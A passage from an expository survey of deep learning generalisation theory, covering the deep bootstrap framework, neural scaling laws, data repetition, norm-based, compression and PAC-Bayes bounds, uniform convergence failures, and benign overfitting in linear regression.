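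This resolves the apparent conflict with the textbook curve for trees, boosting and linear regression. Curth and colleagues leave out deep networks, and their argument about two axes does not transfer easily to them, because Nakkiran and colleagues changed only the width of one architecture. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) partly extends the explanation to neural networks. It approximates each small training step by a linear one, so that a network's prediction becomes a weighted sum of training labels plus a term that does not depend on them. In networks with one hidden layer trained to tell cats from dogs, the effective number of parameters fell past the threshold on test images but kept rising on training images. This is good evidence for shallow networks with squared loss and small learning rates. In every case, however, the effective number of parameters can be computed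 only after training, so it describes the function that training found but does not explain why training found it.

### Repeated examples compared with fresh ones

When training error is zero, the generalisation gap equals the test error, and splitting test error into the two gives nothing new to explain. Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, propose a different split. They compare a network $f_t$, after $t$ steps on a limited training set, with a twin $f_t^{\text{iid}}$ that has the same architecture and settings but receives fresh examples at every step:

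$$\text{test}(f_t)=\text{test}(f_t^{\text{iid}})+\big[\text{test}(f_t)-\text{test}(f_t^{\text{iid}})\big].$$

A network trained on an endless supply of fresh data never sees an example twice, so it cannot return to particular examples and memorise them. Its test error depends only on how fast it learns. If the gap between its test error and that of the same network trained on a small, reused dataset is small, a network that learns quickly from fresh data will also predict well after many passes over the small dataset.

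Testing this takes a lot of data, since matching 100 epochs on 50,000 images requires five million fresh ones. The researchers therefore generated six million images resembling CIFAR-10 with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and labelled them with an accurate classifier. They stopped each comparison when the network with limited data reached 1% training error. For 500 randomly chosen convolutional architectures, with between 70,000 and 5.5 million parameters, the two networks' test errors were often within three percentage points, even though one network had trained on a hundred times as many different images.

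A fully connected network can represent every function that a matching convolutional network can, and both fit 50,000 images almost perfectly, but the convolutional one predicts much better. The usual explanation is that gradient descent is biased towards better solutions in the convolutional network. The fresh-data runs allow a simpler description, which is that the convolutional network learns faster, since its advantage was nearly the same when no data was repeated. A larger training set helps mainly because the network takes longer to fit it and so keeps improving for longer. Data augmentation has much the same effect. Why some architectures learn faster on natural images is still unexplained, but this question concerns optimisation and data rather than the generalisation gap.

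The result has limits that matter for noise fitting. The researchers measured soft error, the average probability that a network gives to wrong classes. Suppose that 30% of cats carry the label "object", as in the experiment by Nakkiran and Bansal. A network with endless data would learn to give "object" a probability of 30%, and if it always chose the more likely label, it would be wrong on 30% of cats. A network that has fitted the noise calls about 30% of new cats objects and is wrong on 42% ($0.7\times0.3+0.3\times0.7$). The soft error is 42% for both networks, so it does not reflect the damage that fitting wrong labels does, and a small difference in soft error is no evidence that such fitting is harmless. In the experiments, test loss also diverged sharply between the two networks, because the one trained on repeated data became extremely confident. The difference between training on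 repeated and endless data was larger with small training sets and without augmentation, and it can be large in linear regression or where test error rises and falls during training.

In *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics*, Barak uses this study to argue that overparameterisation is not crucial to the success of deep learning. He thinks networks are special because they are large in absolute terms, rather than relative to their data. Even very large language models usually have fewer parameters than training tokens. Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi give similar evidence from images. ResNet-101 is competitive on both a billion Instagram photographs and the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, although it can fit only the second set. If success depended on spare parameters, one would expect different architectures to win in the two cases. Barak's conclusion seems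 right for predictive accuracy in general, but it does not explain why networks that fit noisy labels exactly often lose so little accuracy. He adds that performance is just as mysterious without overparameterisation.

### Scaling laws

With fresh data the natural object of study is the learning curve. If $D$ is the number of training tokens and the model is big enough not to hold back progress, the power law for test loss is

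$$L(D)\approx L_\infty+B\,D^{-\alpha},$$

where $L_\infty$ is the loss that no amount of data can remove. A widely used formula from 2022, the Chinchilla law, adds a term for the number of parameters $p$:

$$L(p,D)=E+\frac{A}{p^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}} .$$

Companies fit such formulas to the results of many small training runs and use them to plan expensive runs. They estimate the exponents from those results, whereas a theory would have to derive them.

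Several theories produce power laws from different assumptions. Kernel theories, which apply when a network's representations stay fixed, derive the exponent from how well the target function matches the patterns that the kernel learns most easily. Other accounts relate it to the number of dimensions in which the data really vary. A third account assumes that a task consists of many separate skills, a few of which are needed far more often than the rest. If the $k$-th most common skill is needed with frequency proportional to $k^{-(1+a)}$ and a network has learned the first $K$, the remaining skills contribute a power-law loss of about $K^{-a}$. Cagnetta and colleagues cite two results that complicate this account. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports power-law learning curves for random walks on graphs, where the data contain no obvious power law. Another study, from 2025,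 found power laws when a network had to store more features than it had dimensions. A power law alone is therefore weak evidence for any one of these theories, and predicting the exponent for real data is a harder test.

Cagnetta and colleagues passed that test for limited data, and their derivation is short. The correlation between two tokens that are $k$ positions apart fades roughly like $k^{-\beta}$. A sample of $D$ tokens measures such correlations with a random error of about $D^{-1/2}$, so the sample reveals them only up to the distance where the two are equal:

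$$k^*\approx D^{1/(2\beta)} .$$

A predictor that can use $k$ earlier tokens has an excess uncertainty of about $k^{-\gamma}$ about the next one. Substituting $k^*$ gives

$$L(D)-L_\infty\approx D^{-\gamma/(2\beta)} .$$

For TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, the measured values are $\beta=0.88$ and $\gamma=0.325$, so the exponent is $0.325/1.76\approx0.185$. Doubling the data lengthens the usable context by 48% and cuts the reducible loss by 12%, and halving that loss takes about 42 times as much data. For WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the exponent is 0.141 and halving the loss takes about 136 times as much data. The WikiText exponent has an uncertainty of 0.025, so the true factor could be anywhere from about 65 to nearly 400.

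The theory also predicts how the loss at each context length should depend on the amount of data, and the separate curves merged into one after the predicted rescaling. This is stronger evidence than a single matching slope. However, Cagnetta and colleagues estimated one of the two "data statistics", $\gamma$, from the losses of their best-trained models rather than directly from the text, because even moderately long contexts are too numerous to count. Different architectures gave nearly the same value, which suggests that $\gamma$ is a property of the text.

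The derivation assumes that a network quickly learns to use whatever context the data reveal. This held in transformers for the short contexts that the researchers could check, but they expect it to fail for shallow networks and kernel methods. On artificial data with a hierarchical structure, convolutional networks improved faster than the theory allows, so the exponent does not depend on the data alone. The usable context in the experiments was only a few tens of tokens, whereas the largest language models train on trillions of tokens with contexts of more than 100,000. Experiments are still needed to determine whether the formula holds at that scale.

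### Training on the same text many times

The Chinchilla law assumes that a model sees each token once. This is becoming less realistic because computing power is growing faster than the supply of text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains that the usual fix is to replace $D$ with an effective amount of data in which each further pass counts for less. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) cites the standard estimate from 2023 that data repeated for up to about four passes is almost as useful as fresh text, that worthwhile gains continue until roughly sixteen passes, and that the gains have ended by forty.

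Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found that the form of the law also has to change. The Chinchilla formula adds separate terms for model size and data, so it predicts the same improvement from a larger model however little text there is. A formula that lets the two interact fitted their experiments with repeated data much better. They also estimate that hiding random parts of the input during training helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique text. Explicit regularisation may therefore matter more for language models as text runs short.

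The four passes for language models and the hundred in the deep bootstrap study are not directly comparable. The deep bootstrap study gave its image networks randomly altered copies of each picture and used soft error for the comparison. Language researchers measure loss, and the losses for repeated and fresh data diverged for images too.

Repeating data can even work better than adding new data when an already trained model learns a narrower task. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that, for the same number of updates, language models learning from long worked solutions could do better with many passes over a small set than with one pass over a larger set. In one comparison, a model with seven billion parameters also lost less of its general knowledge when it trained repeatedly on 200 examples than when it saw each example of a larger set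 once.

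## Generalisation bounds, tested on trained networks

The experiments so far measured error on examples held back from training. A generalisation bound is a theorem that should make this unnecessary by using quantities known at the end of training, such as the size of the weights, to guarantee an upper limit on the true error. For practical networks that limit is usually vacuous, meaning too high to be informative.

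### Parameters, norms and margins

The oldest generalisation bounds for networks are based on the number of parameters. For a ReLU network with $L$ layers of width $h$, trained on $n$ examples, they limit the generalisation gap to the order of $Lh/\sqrt n$. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) trained networks with five layers of 1,024 units on MNIST. With all 60,000 training digits, the expression is about 21. Up to a constant factor, this limits the gap to 2,100 percentage points, although the gap cannot exceed 100.

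After the random-label experiments, theorists looked for bounds that depend on the weights that training actually finds. Many of these use the margin, which is the amount by which the score of the correct class exceeds the highest score of any other class, and the spectral norm $\lVert W\rVert_2$, which is the largest factor by which a weight matrix can stretch a vector. If the norms are small, the output cannot change abruptly, and an example with a wide margin should keep its class when the input or the weights change a little. Leaving out logarithms, a typical bound has the form

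$$L_{\mathcal D}(h)\;\le\;\hat L_\gamma(h)+O\!\left(\frac{BL\sqrt h}{\gamma\sqrt n}\;\prod_{k=1}^{L}\lVert W^k\rVert_2\;\cdot\;\text{dist}\right).$$

Here $\hat L_\gamma$ is the share of training examples with a margin below $\gamma$, $B$ is the length of the longest input, and "dist" measures how far the weights have moved from their initial values, relative to the size of the weights. The large values come mainly from the product, which is how much an input would be stretched if every layer stretched it by the maximum amount. Five layers, each with a norm of 10, together contribute a factor of 100,000, even if no real image is stretched nearly that much.

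Large constants can weaken a bound just as much. *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro, 2020) examines a norm bound for linear models. The bound can explain why a perfect fit to noisy data can predict well only if its leading factor is 1. The published theorem has a factor of $200{,}000\log^3 n$, which is about 250 million for 50,000 examples.

Nagarajan and Kolter found that the bounds can grow with more training data, which is a worse problem than their size. They trained networks on MNIST, one example at a time, until 99% of the training digits had a margin of at least 10, and repeated this with larger training sets. Test error fell roughly as $n^{-0.43}$ while the bounds rose as $n^{0.68}$, so the bounds cannot explain why more data helped. With sixteen times as much data, the error fell to less than a third and the bounds grew more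 than sixfold. The product of the spectral norms grew about in proportion to $n$, which more than cancelled the $\sqrt n$ in the denominator. The problem was less severe with larger batches.

### A classifier that uniform convergence cannot certify

Nagarajan and Kolter suspected that uniform convergence itself was at fault, and built an example to prove that it can fail. Each input has two parts, $x=(x_1,x_2)$. The short part $x_1=2yu$ carries the signal, where $y=\pm1$ is the label and $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt n$. The long part $x_2$ is Gaussian noise with $D$ coordinates, where $D$ is much larger than the number of examples. Each coordinate has variance $32/D$, so the squared length of $x_2$ is close to 32.

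A linear classifier starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step that raises its score for the correct label on every training example. Its weights are then

$$w_1=2nu,\qquad w_2=\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,x_2^{(i)} .$$

The classifier has learned the signal and has also added up the noise vectors of all the training examples. On a new example, the signal contributes $w_1\cdot x_1=4y$ and the noise contributes almost nothing, because in so many dimensions a new noise vector is nearly perpendicular to the old ones. The classifier is therefore almost always right on new examples. On a training example, the noise contributes a further $32y$, because that example's own noise vector is part of the sum.

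Reversing the sign of every noise vector in the training set, while keeping the signals and labels, gives a mirrored set that was exactly as likely to be drawn as the original, because Gaussian noise is symmetric. The classifier's output on these mirrored examples is about $4y-32y=-28y$, so it misclassifies every one of them.

A uniform convergence guarantee can fail on a share $\delta$ of all possible training sets. On the rest, it must bound the gap between true error and training-set error for every classifier on every set. If $\delta$ is at most a quarter, at least half of all training sets remain together with their mirror images. Some classifier then has a true error below a tiny $\varepsilon$ but an error of 100% on one of the remaining sets. The bound is therefore at least $1-\varepsilon$.

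The class in this argument is already as small as possible, because it contains only classifiers that the algorithm produces from the remaining training sets, and all of them predict well. Even a perfect description of implicit regularisation would therefore not make the bound useful in this example. A good bound is easy to prove if the noise weights $w_2$ are deleted, but it applies to a different classifier.

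Nagarajan and Kolter then looked for the same effect in a trained network. They placed two classes of points on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in a thousand dimensions and trained a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units to separate them. Test error fell as the training set grew. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and swapped its label, the network misclassified every moved point, even with about 60,000 of them. Its decision boundary ran between the spheres in most places but bulged across them near each training point. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks in general are simple on a large scale and irregular close to the training data.

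The theorem applies only to two-sided bounds, which control the difference between training and true error in both directions. The classifier does worse on the mirrored set than on new data, but a guarantee only needs to rule out the opposite case, where it does worse on new data than on the set used to measure it. Nagarajan and Kolter reply that existing proofs in effect control both directions, and show that this includes standard PAC-Bayes bounds (explained below). According to the blog post *the other paper that killed deep learning theory*, later one-sided bounds have had little practical success. The theorem also leaves open what happens with explicit regularisation.

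Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, propose to apply uniform convergence to a stand-in. If $\hat h$ fits the training data exactly and $g$ is a related predictor that fits them less well, then

$$L_{\mathcal D}(\hat h)=\big[L_{\mathcal D}(\hat h)-L_{\mathcal D}(g)\big]+\big[L_{\mathcal D}(g)-L_S(g)\big]+L_S(g).$$

Uniform convergence only has to control the middle bracket. For noisy linear regression, they chose as $g$ the predictor that training on the same inputs without label noise would have produced. In an example modelled on the one above, discarding a few bits of information about the training set was enough. This works, but uniform convergence alone is still not enough, because a separate argument has to show that $\hat h$ and $g$ have similar true errors.

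Zhou and colleagues keep the original predictor and narrow the class. They study a linear regression with noise variance $\sigma^2$ in which the perfect fit with the smallest norm is known to approach the best possible error, $\sigma^2$. A uniform convergence bound over all weight vectors with at most that norm goes to infinity as the data grow. They then consider only vectors that fit the training data perfectly and have at most $\alpha$ times the smallest norm. Among these vectors, the worst true error approaches $\alpha^2\sigma^2$, so a norm 10% above the minimum raises the limiting error by at most 21%. The guarantee in this setting requires both a perfect fit and a low norm. Restricting guarantees to perfect fits is an old technique in learning theory, and *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) also reports that it works here where ordinary uniform convergence cannot. However,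 the proof depends on Gaussian data, a linear model and exact constants, and bounds for deep networks are far from having exact constants.

### Paying for a network in bits

Another kind of theorem gives each function its own guarantee. A computer can store only countably many different networks. Before seeing the data, one assigns every candidate $h$ a weight $P(h)$, called a prior, so that the weights add up to at most 1. For a single candidate whose error lies between 0 and 1, the one-sided version of the opinion-poll bound is

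$$\Pr\big[L_{\mathcal D}(h)\ge L_S(h)+t\big]\le e^{-2nt^2}.$$

The classical argument allows every candidate the same chance of a misleading result. Here a candidate's allowance is $P(h)\,\delta$, so favoured candidates get more of it. Setting $e^{-2nt^2}=P(h)\,\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives the margin of safety that each one needs. The allowances add up to at most $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, therefore, every $h$ at once satisfies

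$$L_{\mathcal D}(h)\le L_S(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\log\frac1{P(h)}+\log\frac1\delta}{2n}} .$$

As this holds for all candidates together, it holds for the one that training picks, whatever the training method.

A convenient prior gives weight $2^{-K}$ to a network that takes $K$ bits to store in some format fixed beforehand. (The weights add up to at most 1 if no file is the beginning of another.) Then $\log 1/P(h)$ is $K\log 2$. Take 50,000 training examples and $\delta=0.05$. For a network that compresses to 8,000 bits, or one kilobyte, the square root is

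$$\sqrt{\frac{5{,}545+3}{100{,}000}}\approx0.24,$$

so its true error is at most 24 percentage points above its training error. A network with 11 million uncompressed 32-bit parameters takes up 352 million bits, and the square root is about 49. The bound becomes vacuous at about 18 kilobytes. To guarantee a gap of five points, the whole network would have to fit into some 45 bytes.

Trained networks are surprisingly compressible. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* cites a 2022 result by Lotfi and colleagues, who proved with 95% confidence that a network with millions of parameters has an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10. The unregularised Inception network in the random-label experiments, a different model, had a measured test error of 14.25%, so the bound is in a realistic range.

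### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds extend this idea from one network to a probability distribution $Q$ over networks. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) A common form is

$$\mathbb E_{h\sim Q}L_{\mathcal D}(h)\le \mathbb E_{h\sim Q}L_S(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\log\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}}{2n}},\qquad \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb E_{h\sim Q}\log\frac{Q(h)}{P(h)} .$$

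If $Q$ puts all its weight on one network, the KL term is $\log 1/P(h)$ and the bound is almost the same as the earlier one. Spreading $Q$ out makes the KL term smaller. Suppose the prior treats a million networks equally and a thousand of them fit the data equally well. The KL term is $\log 1{,}000{,}000\approx13.8$ if $Q$ picks one of the thousand, but only $\log 1{,}000\approx6.9$ if $Q$ is spread evenly over all of them. In a real network, $Q$ can cover a whole region of weight settings if small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. Low sharpness can therefore give a tighter bound.

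*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* recounts that the PAC-Bayes bounds Dziugaite and Roy computed in 2017 were informative for networks trained on the real MNIST labels and vacuous for networks trained on noisy ones. VC dimension and Rademacher complexity cannot make that distinction. The tightest published bounds often come from fitting the prior to one part of the training data and evaluating the bound on the rest. This is legitimate, but the bound then does not explain the part of the learning that went into the prior.

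Nagarajan and Kolter objected in 2019 that the small bounds were for altered networks. Their group's blog, Locus Lab (2019), explains that these networks had random or compressed weights, and that bounds for the original network were large and grew with the number of parameters. Wilson has since replied that the countable bound applies directly to an ordinary network with fixed weights, that compressed networks often perform nearly as well as the originals, and that the newest bounds for language models don't require such compression. These replies weaken the objection, though it still applies to the early results.

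Generalisation bounds are harder to prove for language models, because the loss has no upper limit and neighbouring tokens are not independent. Wilson reports that Lotfi and colleagues and Finzi and colleagues have proved non-vacuous bounds for models with billions of parameters, and that some of these bounds get tighter as the models grow. Large models can have non-vacuous bounds because the formula depends on the number of bits per training example, for which the limit is a little under three. The large CIFAR-10 network above has about 7,000 bits per example, whereas a language model trained on twenty tokens per parameter and stored at four bits per parameter has only 0.2 bits per token. If tokens were independent and the loss lay between 0 and 1, the square-root term in the bound would be about 0.26 for this language model.

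These bounds have more difficulty with networks that fit noise. Suppose that 20% of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training labels are replaced with random wrong ones and that a network fits them all. Which labels are wrong, and what they were changed to, is unpredictable, so a description of the network must on average contain all of that information. This is about 1.36 bits per image, or 68,000 bits in total, which makes the square-root term of the bound 0.69 on its own. A network that predicted the true label of every new image would be wrong on only 20% of equally noisy test labels. The bound rises with noise, as it should, but it cannot distinguish harmless overfitting from harmful overfitting. Wilson's claim that these frameworks account for benign overfitting is too strong in this respect.

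### Ranking thousands of networks

A bound too loose to give a useful guarantee might still contain a quantity, such as a norm or sharpness, that is consistently smaller in networks with a smaller generalisation gap. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested 40 measures for this relationship. They trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers, varying the batch size, learning rate, optimiser, depth, width, dropout and weight decay. They trained every network to the same loss so that differences in training error would not distort the comparison.

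For each pair of networks, Jiang and colleagues checked whether the one with the higher value of a measure also had the larger generalisation gap. Kendall's $\tau$ summarises the results, from $-1$ for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. A measure can score well for the wrong reason. One that depended only on depth, and ranked networks of equal depth at random, would have reached $\tau=0.362$. They therefore also compared networks that differed in a single setting, and averaged the results over all seven settings. The depth measure scored only 0.11 on this stricter test.

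Many norm-based measures failed badly. The product of spectral norms, the core of the margin bounds, had a strong negative correlation with the generalisation gap, so networks with a larger product tended to generalise better. Sharpness-based measures, including PAC-Bayes ones, did best overall. Training speed and the amount of gradient noise were also informative in some cases. These correlations cannot show that low sharpness causes good generalisation, since a change in batch size, for example, could affect both.

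The averages also hid failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) examined 24 of these measures in 1.6 million comparisons and judged each by its worst setting rather than its average. Every measure had at least one setting in which it always predicted the wrong direction of change. Most of the measures correctly predicted the effect of a larger training set, which is useful but is also the easiest effect to predict. An engineer cannot use a measure that predicts only this effect to choose between two architectures.

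*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) is a reply to Jiang and colleagues. There is a simple reason to expect that no measure gives a tight bound for every source of data. Suppose a network has fitted a training set with random two-way labels. If the labels of new images are random too, the network will be wrong half the time. If they come from a source that labels every image exactly as the network does, it will never be wrong. The training set and the network are the same in both cases, so any measure computed from them has the same value. A bound that is valid for the random source must therefore be far too pessimistic for the other one. A bound can be tight on the data that people care about only if it favours some sources over others.

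### What simplicity explains

Wilson and Sterkenburg and colleagues disagree about what follows from that. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson argues that the countable and PAC-Bayes bounds already explain why large networks predict well. The recipe is a very flexible class of functions together with a "soft" preference for simple ones, which rules nothing out. His illustration is a polynomial $\sum_j w_jx^j$ of high degree whose penalty grows with the power,

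$$\sum_j\gamma^j w_j^2,\qquad \gamma>1 .$$

Ordinary weight decay penalises all the coefficients equally, whereas the graded penalty penalises those of higher powers more. With the graded penalty, the polynomial fits a straight line to points that lie on one, and uses higher powers only when they are needed to fit the data. Wilson fitted polynomials to data from three functions of differing complexity. For every function and every amount of data, a polynomial of degree 15 with the graded penalty did at least as well as an unpenalised one of degree 2 or 15. Wilson argues that large networks have a similar built-in preference for simple fits. After training, they can often be stored in less memory than smaller networks can, and real data also tend to have short descriptions.

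Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that "simplicity" has changed its meaning. In the classical theory it means the low capacity of a class of functions, and a theorem connects low capacity to a small gap between training and test error without assuming anything about how simple the world is. In the newer explanations it means the simplicity of a single function, such as a low norm or a short description. Simplicity in this sense depends on the description language, and they know of no theorem that connects it to good prediction. In their view, compression bounds do not provide this connection, because they are tight only when the functions that fit the data happen to be ones the prior favours.

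The proof of the countable bound supports them on this point. Like the classical counting argument, it holds for irregular functions as well as smooth ones, as long as the weights $P(h)$ are fixed in advance. If a highly irregular function were given a one-bit name and then happened to fit all 50,000 examples, the theorem would guarantee a true error of at most 0.6%. Sterkenburg and colleagues add that the bound is essentially a case of structural risk minimisation, the classical method of penalising functions from richer subclasses.

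Wilson's best answer is that the bound holds for any source of data. If a network fits its training images and compresses to one kilobyte in a format chosen beforehand, its generalisation gap is almost certainly below 24 percentage points. One can measure whether a network compresses, and a network trained on random labels does not. Wilson also addresses the choice of language. Translating descriptions from one programming language into another adds at most the length of a translation program, usually a few kilobytes, which is negligible beside terabytes of data. This is convincing for language models but not for CIFAR-10, where a single extra kilobyte can add 24 points to the bound.

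The bound does not explain why a compressible network that fits the data exists. Lotfi and colleagues attribute it to the "tremendous amount of structure" in real data sets, and Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that this is exactly the kind of assumption they mean. They are right that this assumption accounts for low test error, which is compatible with Wilson's correct point that the guarantee itself does not need it. The remaining problem is an empirical one about natural data and why training finds the compressible solutions.

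Sterkenburg and colleagues doubt that a general claim such as "the world is simple" will settle the question. They don't endorse any particular alternative, but one they discuss is to study one kind of data at a time, which they see as something of a retreat from a general principle. Batterman and Woodward, for instance, argued in 2025 that photographs have statistical regularities, including power laws and correlations among many pixels, that deep networks are well suited to exploit. In the same year, Teney and colleagues reported that the simplicity preference of ReLU networks is close to ideal for classifying images but unsuitable for some other problems, such as learning from tables of data.

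## Linear models that fit noise exactly and still predict

In linear regression, theorists can calculate exactly how much fitting noise harms prediction. The model predicts $w\cdot x$, a weighted sum of $p$ fixed features, and training adjusts the weights $w$. If there are more features than training examples, infinitely many weight vectors fit every label exactly, including any noise in the labels. Some of these fits predict well and others badly, so accuracy on new data depends on which one training reaches.

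### The shortest perfect fit

Let the rows of the matrix $X$ be the $n$ training inputs, and let $y$ list their labels. The gradient of the loss $\tfrac12\lVert Xw-y\rVert^2$ is $X^\top(Xw-y)$, a weighted sum of the training inputs. Gradient descent that starts from $w=0$ therefore only ever adds up multiples of training inputs. Suppose it arrives at a perfect fit $\hat w$. Any other perfect fit has the form $\hat w+v$ with $Xv=0$, so $v$ is perpendicular to every training input and hence to $\hat w$. By Pythagoras' theorem,

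$$\lVert \hat w+v\rVert^2=\lVert\hat w\rVert^2+\lVert v\rVert^2 .$$

No perfect fit is shorter than $\hat w=X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}y$, which is why it is known as the minimum-norm solution.

A linear model can fit a single training input $(1,2)$ with label 5 using many different weights, including $(5,0)$, $(3,1)$ and $(1,2)$. Gradient descent changes the weights only along the direction of the input. If the learning rate is small enough for training to converge, gradient descent from zero therefore ends at $(1,2)$, the shortest weight vector that fits. From $(2,-1)$ it ends at $(3,1)$ instead, because the part of the weights perpendicular to the input never changes. The preference for short weights comes from the starting point and the form of the gradient rather than from the loss, which makes this the simplest case of implicit regularisation.

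### What the noise costs

Suppose the features are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1, and each label is $\beta\cdot x$ plus noise with variance 1. Even a perfect model has a squared error of 1 on new labels because of the noise. For $p>n+1$, the minimum-norm solution has an expected error above that of

$$\frac{n}{p-n-1}+\Big(1-\frac np\Big)\lVert\beta\rVert^2 .$$

The first term is the error from fitting noise, and the second is the error from the part of the signal that the model doesn't capture. With fewer features than examples, least squares has a unique solution, for which the first term is $p/(n-p-1)$ and the second is zero. The table gives the values for 100 training examples.

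| Features | Error from noise | Share of signal lost |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 | 0 |
| 90 | 10 | 0 |
| 110 | 11.1 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The error from noise grows without limit as $p$ approaches $n$ from either side, and this is the peak in double descent. When there are about as many features as examples, the model can fit some patterns of labels only by using very large weights.

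With 10,000 features, the inputs are nearly perpendicular, and each has a length of about 100. To fit one unit of noise in one label, the weights need to move only 1/100 in the direction of that input. This changes the prediction on a new input by about 1/100, so a hundred such corrections add a variance of $100\times(1/100)^2=0.01$.

The same geometry that makes the noise harmless also removes most of the signal. The minimum-norm solution is a linear combination of the 100 training inputs, and 100 random directions in 10,000 dimensions capture on average only 1% of the squared length of $\beta$. If the signal has variance 1, the total excess error is 11.2 with 110 features, 1.01 with 1,000 and 1.00 with 10,000. The error does fall a second time as features are added, but only to about 1, which is the excess error of a model that ignores the input and always predicts zero.

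The model is useful only if its features differ in strength and the strong ones suit the target. Lavie and colleagues give an example with Legendre polynomials, a family with one polynomial for each degree. On the interval from −1 to 1, the polynomial of degree ten has a mean square of 1/21, compared with 1 for the constant, so it needs a squared coefficient 21 times as large to contribute as much. The minimum-norm solution therefore fits the data with low degrees where it can and uses high ones sparingly, mostly to reach the noisy points. They fitted three different target functions and varied how fast the polynomials shrink with degree. With fewer polynomials than data points, this scaling had no effect, but they had to choose the number of polynomials carefully. With many more polynomials than points, the exact number hardly mattered, and a wide range of scalings worked well.

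### Strong directions and weak ones

In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2020), Bartlett, Long, Lugosi and Tsigler worked out when the minimum-norm solution approaches the best possible error despite fitting noisy labels. Let $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$ be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions. Two effective ranks describe what remains after the $k$ strongest directions:

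$$r_k=\frac{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i}{\lambda_{k+1}},\qquad R_k=\frac{\big(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}.$$

If the remaining directions all have the same variance, both ranks equal their number. If a few dominate, both are smaller. Let $k^*$ be the smallest $k$ for which $r_k\ge bn$, where $b$ is a fixed constant. The directions up to $k^*$ count as strong and the rest as weak. Up to constant factors, noise of variance $\sigma^2$ then adds an error of

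$$\sigma^2\Big(\frac{k^*}{n}+\frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\Big).$$

Overfitting is benign if $k^*/n$, $n/R_{k^*}$ and $r_0/n$ all go to zero as the number of examples $n$ grows. The first condition requires few strong directions compared with $n$, and the second requires very many weak directions of similar variance. The third requires the total variance to be small compared with $n$ times the largest single variance, because otherwise the weak directions obscure the signal.

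Suppose there are 100 examples, five strong features with variance 1, and 10,000 weak features with variance 0.0001. Fitting all the noise then adds about $5/100+100/10{,}000=0.06$ times the noise variance to the expected test error. Ordinary regression on the five strong features alone, which does not fit the noise exactly, would add 0.053 times the noise variance. The weak features act on the strong ones like weight decay, because they add to $XX^\top$ a matrix close to the identity times their total variance. That total is 1 here, so each strong coefficient keeps a fraction $100/(100+1)$ of its proper size. If each weak feature had variance 0.01 instead, the total would be 100 and the strong coefficients would shrink by half.

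Bartlett and colleagues call this effect self-induced regularisation. They distinguish it from implicit regularisation, which comes from gradient descent, because it comes from the variances of the data. Both are necessary, since a perfect fit other than the one with the smallest weight vector could put very large weights on the weak features.

They describe the resulting predictor as a sum $\hat f=\hat f_0+\Delta$. The simple component $\hat f_0$ makes the useful predictions, and classical theory explains why it works. The spiky component $\Delta$ adds the difference between $\hat f_0$ and the label at each training point. In the example with 10,000 weak features and noise of variance 1, $\Delta$ is typically about 1 on a training input and about 0.1 on a new one. The same decomposition works for an old smoothing method that predicts a weighted average of nearby labels. If the weight goes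 to infinity as the distance to a training point goes to zero, the curve passes through every noisy label, but it does so through spikes so narrow that new points rarely fall on them.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic

Mallinar and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that many methods fall between harmless overfitting and the severe overfitting at the peak. They call overfitting benign if the excess error goes to zero with more data, tempered if it settles at a positive value, and catastrophic if it grows without limit. The standard example of tempered overfitting is the nearest-neighbour rule, whose error on noisy labels settles at up to about twice the lowest achievable error.

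The equal-variance model can belong to any of the three classes, depending on how $p$ grows with $n$. The error from noise settles near 1 if $p$ stays at twice $n$, goes to zero if $p$ grows much faster than $n$, and diverges if the two stay about equal. The class also depends on how the variances decay. If $\lambda_i=i^{-a}$ with $a>1$, then $r_k$ is about $k/(a-1)$, so $k^*$ grows in proportion to $n$. Power-law variances lead to tempered overfitting because $k^*/n$ does not go to zero.

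According to Mallinar and colleagues, deep networks that fit all their noisy training labels are also tempered, while networks whose training is stopped early can be benign. The label-noise experiments by Zhang and colleagues and by Nakkiran and Bansal are consistent with this, because networks that fitted more wrong labels made correspondingly more mistakes on new images. The term "benign overfitting" therefore understates the harm that fitting noise usually does to a network's predictions. A theory of deep learning has to explain why that harm is only moderate.

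### Good prediction with a bad fit

The weak features can regularise too much. Ranade and Sahai (2026), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, study a linear model in which a perfect fit to the training data predicts poorly, and every good predictor that training can reach fits that data badly. Inputs have one signal direction with variance $\gamma$ and $d$ nuisance directions with variance 1. The correct output is the signal rescaled to variance 1, so the labels contain no noise. To keep the algebra exact, they idealise the training inputs, which all have the same signal, the label 1, and nuisance parts that are mutually perpendicular and equally long.

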